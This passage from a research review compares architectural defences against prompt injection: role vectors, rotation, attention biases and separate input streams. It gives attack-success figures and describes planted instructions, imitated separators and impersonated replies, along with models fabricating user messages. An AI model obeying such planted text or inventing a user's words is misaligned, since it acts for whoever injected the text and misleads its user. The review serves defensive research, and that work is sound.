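| Llama 3.1 8B, answer pairs | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

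Adding vectors at every layer worked best each time, with attacks succeeding between 1.4 and about 9 times less often than with the next best method. Panickssery and Ackerman also got better results from adding their vectors throughout the network than only at the input. The models' general ability mostly stayed the same, but the quality of Llama 3.1 8B's answers fell by 4.2% after training on correct answers.

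Even a role vector that is impossible to forge can be too small to affect the network. Qwen's internal activations are much larger than Llama's, and role vectors of the usual starting size had too little effect on them, so Kariyappa and Suh had to start with vectors five times as large.

*Origin Is All You Need* (2026) marks each token's embedding and also changes how strongly tokens of different origins attend to one another. The design adds a learned number B to the attention score before the network turns the scores into weights. A token's weight is proportional to exp(score + B), so B = −3 would reduce a web page's influence on a user token to about 5% of what it was, before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. The paper calls this a "physical-level separation", but any finite B leaves some influence. A complete block would be no use for an assistant that has to summarise the page.

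### A separate stream for each role

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, giving each role its own stream instead of putting all the roles into one sequence. The streams are arranged like a table, with a column for each role and a row for each time step. The software fills the input columns with what users or tools send, and the model writes only in the output columns. At each step, the model reads all the earlier rows and predicts the next token for every output column. It numbers positions separately in each stream and adds a learned vector for that stream to each of its tokens.

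The main purpose was to let a model read, think and answer at the same time. For the security test, Su and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B on Alpaca data rearranged into system, user and assistant streams. They trained comparison models on the same data in a single stream. The training data contained no planted instructions.

| Measure | Qwen2.5 7B, one stream | Qwen2.5 7B, separate streams | Qwen3 4B, one stream | Qwen3 4B, separate streams |
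|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions obeyed, StruQ | 76.0% | 42.2% | 80.7% | 41.9% |
| Successful attacks, TensorTrust | 75.6% | 54.8% | 74.6% | 47.1% |
| Successful attacks, Gandalf | 97.6% | 96.2% | 98.8% | 95.7% |
| Instruction following, first score | 44.4 | 43.6 | 39.6 | 49.7 |
| Instruction following, second score | 32.0 | 32.9 | 51.8 | 60.2 |

The streams made almost no difference in the Gandalf test, where an attacker can keep trying to extract a secret. They helped considerably in the other tests, with no clear drawback. In separate efficiency experiments, Qwen3 4B scored nearly as well on school maths with streams (88.9%) as without them (89.4%).

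The stream models differed from the others in their position numbers, embeddings and attention all at once, so it is hard to know how much the separation itself contributed. Rotation did about as well on one comparable test, StruQ with Qwen2.5 7B. ASIDE's rotation reduced the success rate of planted instructions from 60.3% to 34.7%, and streams reduced it from 76.0% to 42.2%, a relative reduction of a little over 40% in both cases. The studies used different baselines, so this does not establish that the methods are equally good, but it gives little reason to think the more elaborate stream design separates sources better.

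The streams are also not fully isolated, because each can attend to everything earlier in the others. Su and colleagues list one-way connections between streams as a possible next step for security.

### Obeying less and attributing better

These studies mainly measured whether a model followed text it should have ignored. None asked its redesigned model questions like those in the "Who Said What" test, so a model that follows such text less often may not be better at identifying who wrote it. The probe on ASIDE's activations comes closer to testing this, but the researchers put the role into those activations, so finding it there does not show that the model would use it to answer such questions.

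Edelman and colleagues also point out that the studies of position gaps, added vectors and separate streams did not test imitations of special tokens. Some tested related tricks. One of Wu and colleagues' tests included an imitated assistant reply, and the invented exchanges in Panickssery and Ackerman's test had typed speaker labels. When training included no planted instructions, role vectors raised the model's success rate on Wu and colleagues' imitated reply from 7.2% to 40.4%, but it still failed more than half the time.

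In principle, marking every token should help with imitations, because the tokens of a false separator still carry the mark of their true source. But a model trained without imitations might still follow the latest separator, as the toy networks did, and ignore the marks.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that positions and ordinary markers cannot guarantee that trusted text stays separate from untrusted text. A tag could guarantee this if nobody could produce it by typing and the network preserved it through every layer. The paper counts ASIDE as an early example. ASIDE's tag, a rotation, cannot be typed, but nothing in the design forces later layers to preserve the rotation or act on it. In one test, planted instructions still succeeded 28.1% of the time.

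These tests also use a simpler set of roles than an agent does. ASIDE has two, and Kariyappa and Suh put system and user instructions in the same category. Su and colleagues placed the planted text in the user stream, so their test does not show whether a model can distinguish a web page's text from its user's. The main tests of added vectors, rotation and per-layer signals used a single exchange, but people have reported invented user messages mostly in long sessions.

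Token marks might still help with that error. If the model wrote "Please deploy" in its own turn, the software would mark the words as output, even if they sounded like the user. With separate streams, the words would appear in the model's column, and a program could check the user's column before publishing anything. But the software can mark tokens incorrectly. Many tool results in Claude Code's logs had the user role, and a role vector based on those labels would repeat the mistake on every token.

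Edelman and colleagues propose using the software's record of where each passage came from, without redesigning the model. They train a probe to read the role the model assigns to each passage, then flag the passage if that role differs from the true one. This can detect the model's confusion but doesn't correct it. The probe was trained only on conversations filled with random tokens, yet it separated clean examples from impersonations almost perfectly.

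### Learning the signal late

All the models in these experiments had finished pretraining before source marks were introduced, and a fine-tuning set of 50,000 examples is tiny compared with the pretraining data. Several designs are meant to compensate by making the signal stronger or harder to remove. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) instead adds token-specific adjustments to each role's fixed vector.

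Wu and colleagues suggest introducing role vectors during pretraining, which would need labels on each part of a text, not just on whole documents. Such labels are scarce, which is partly why Zverev and colleagues chose a fixed rotation instead of learning two separate embeddings for every word, which would require a lot of labelled text.

Researchers could use the small networks of Edelman and colleagues to test, with little compute, how much the timing matters, because they know the source of every token in that invented language. One group of networks could receive role vectors from the first step of pretraining, with an "unknown" vector for the unlabelled conversations. Another group could receive them only from chat tuning onwards. The existing tests with misleading wording and imitation markers would then show whether an early start makes networks rely on the role vectors.
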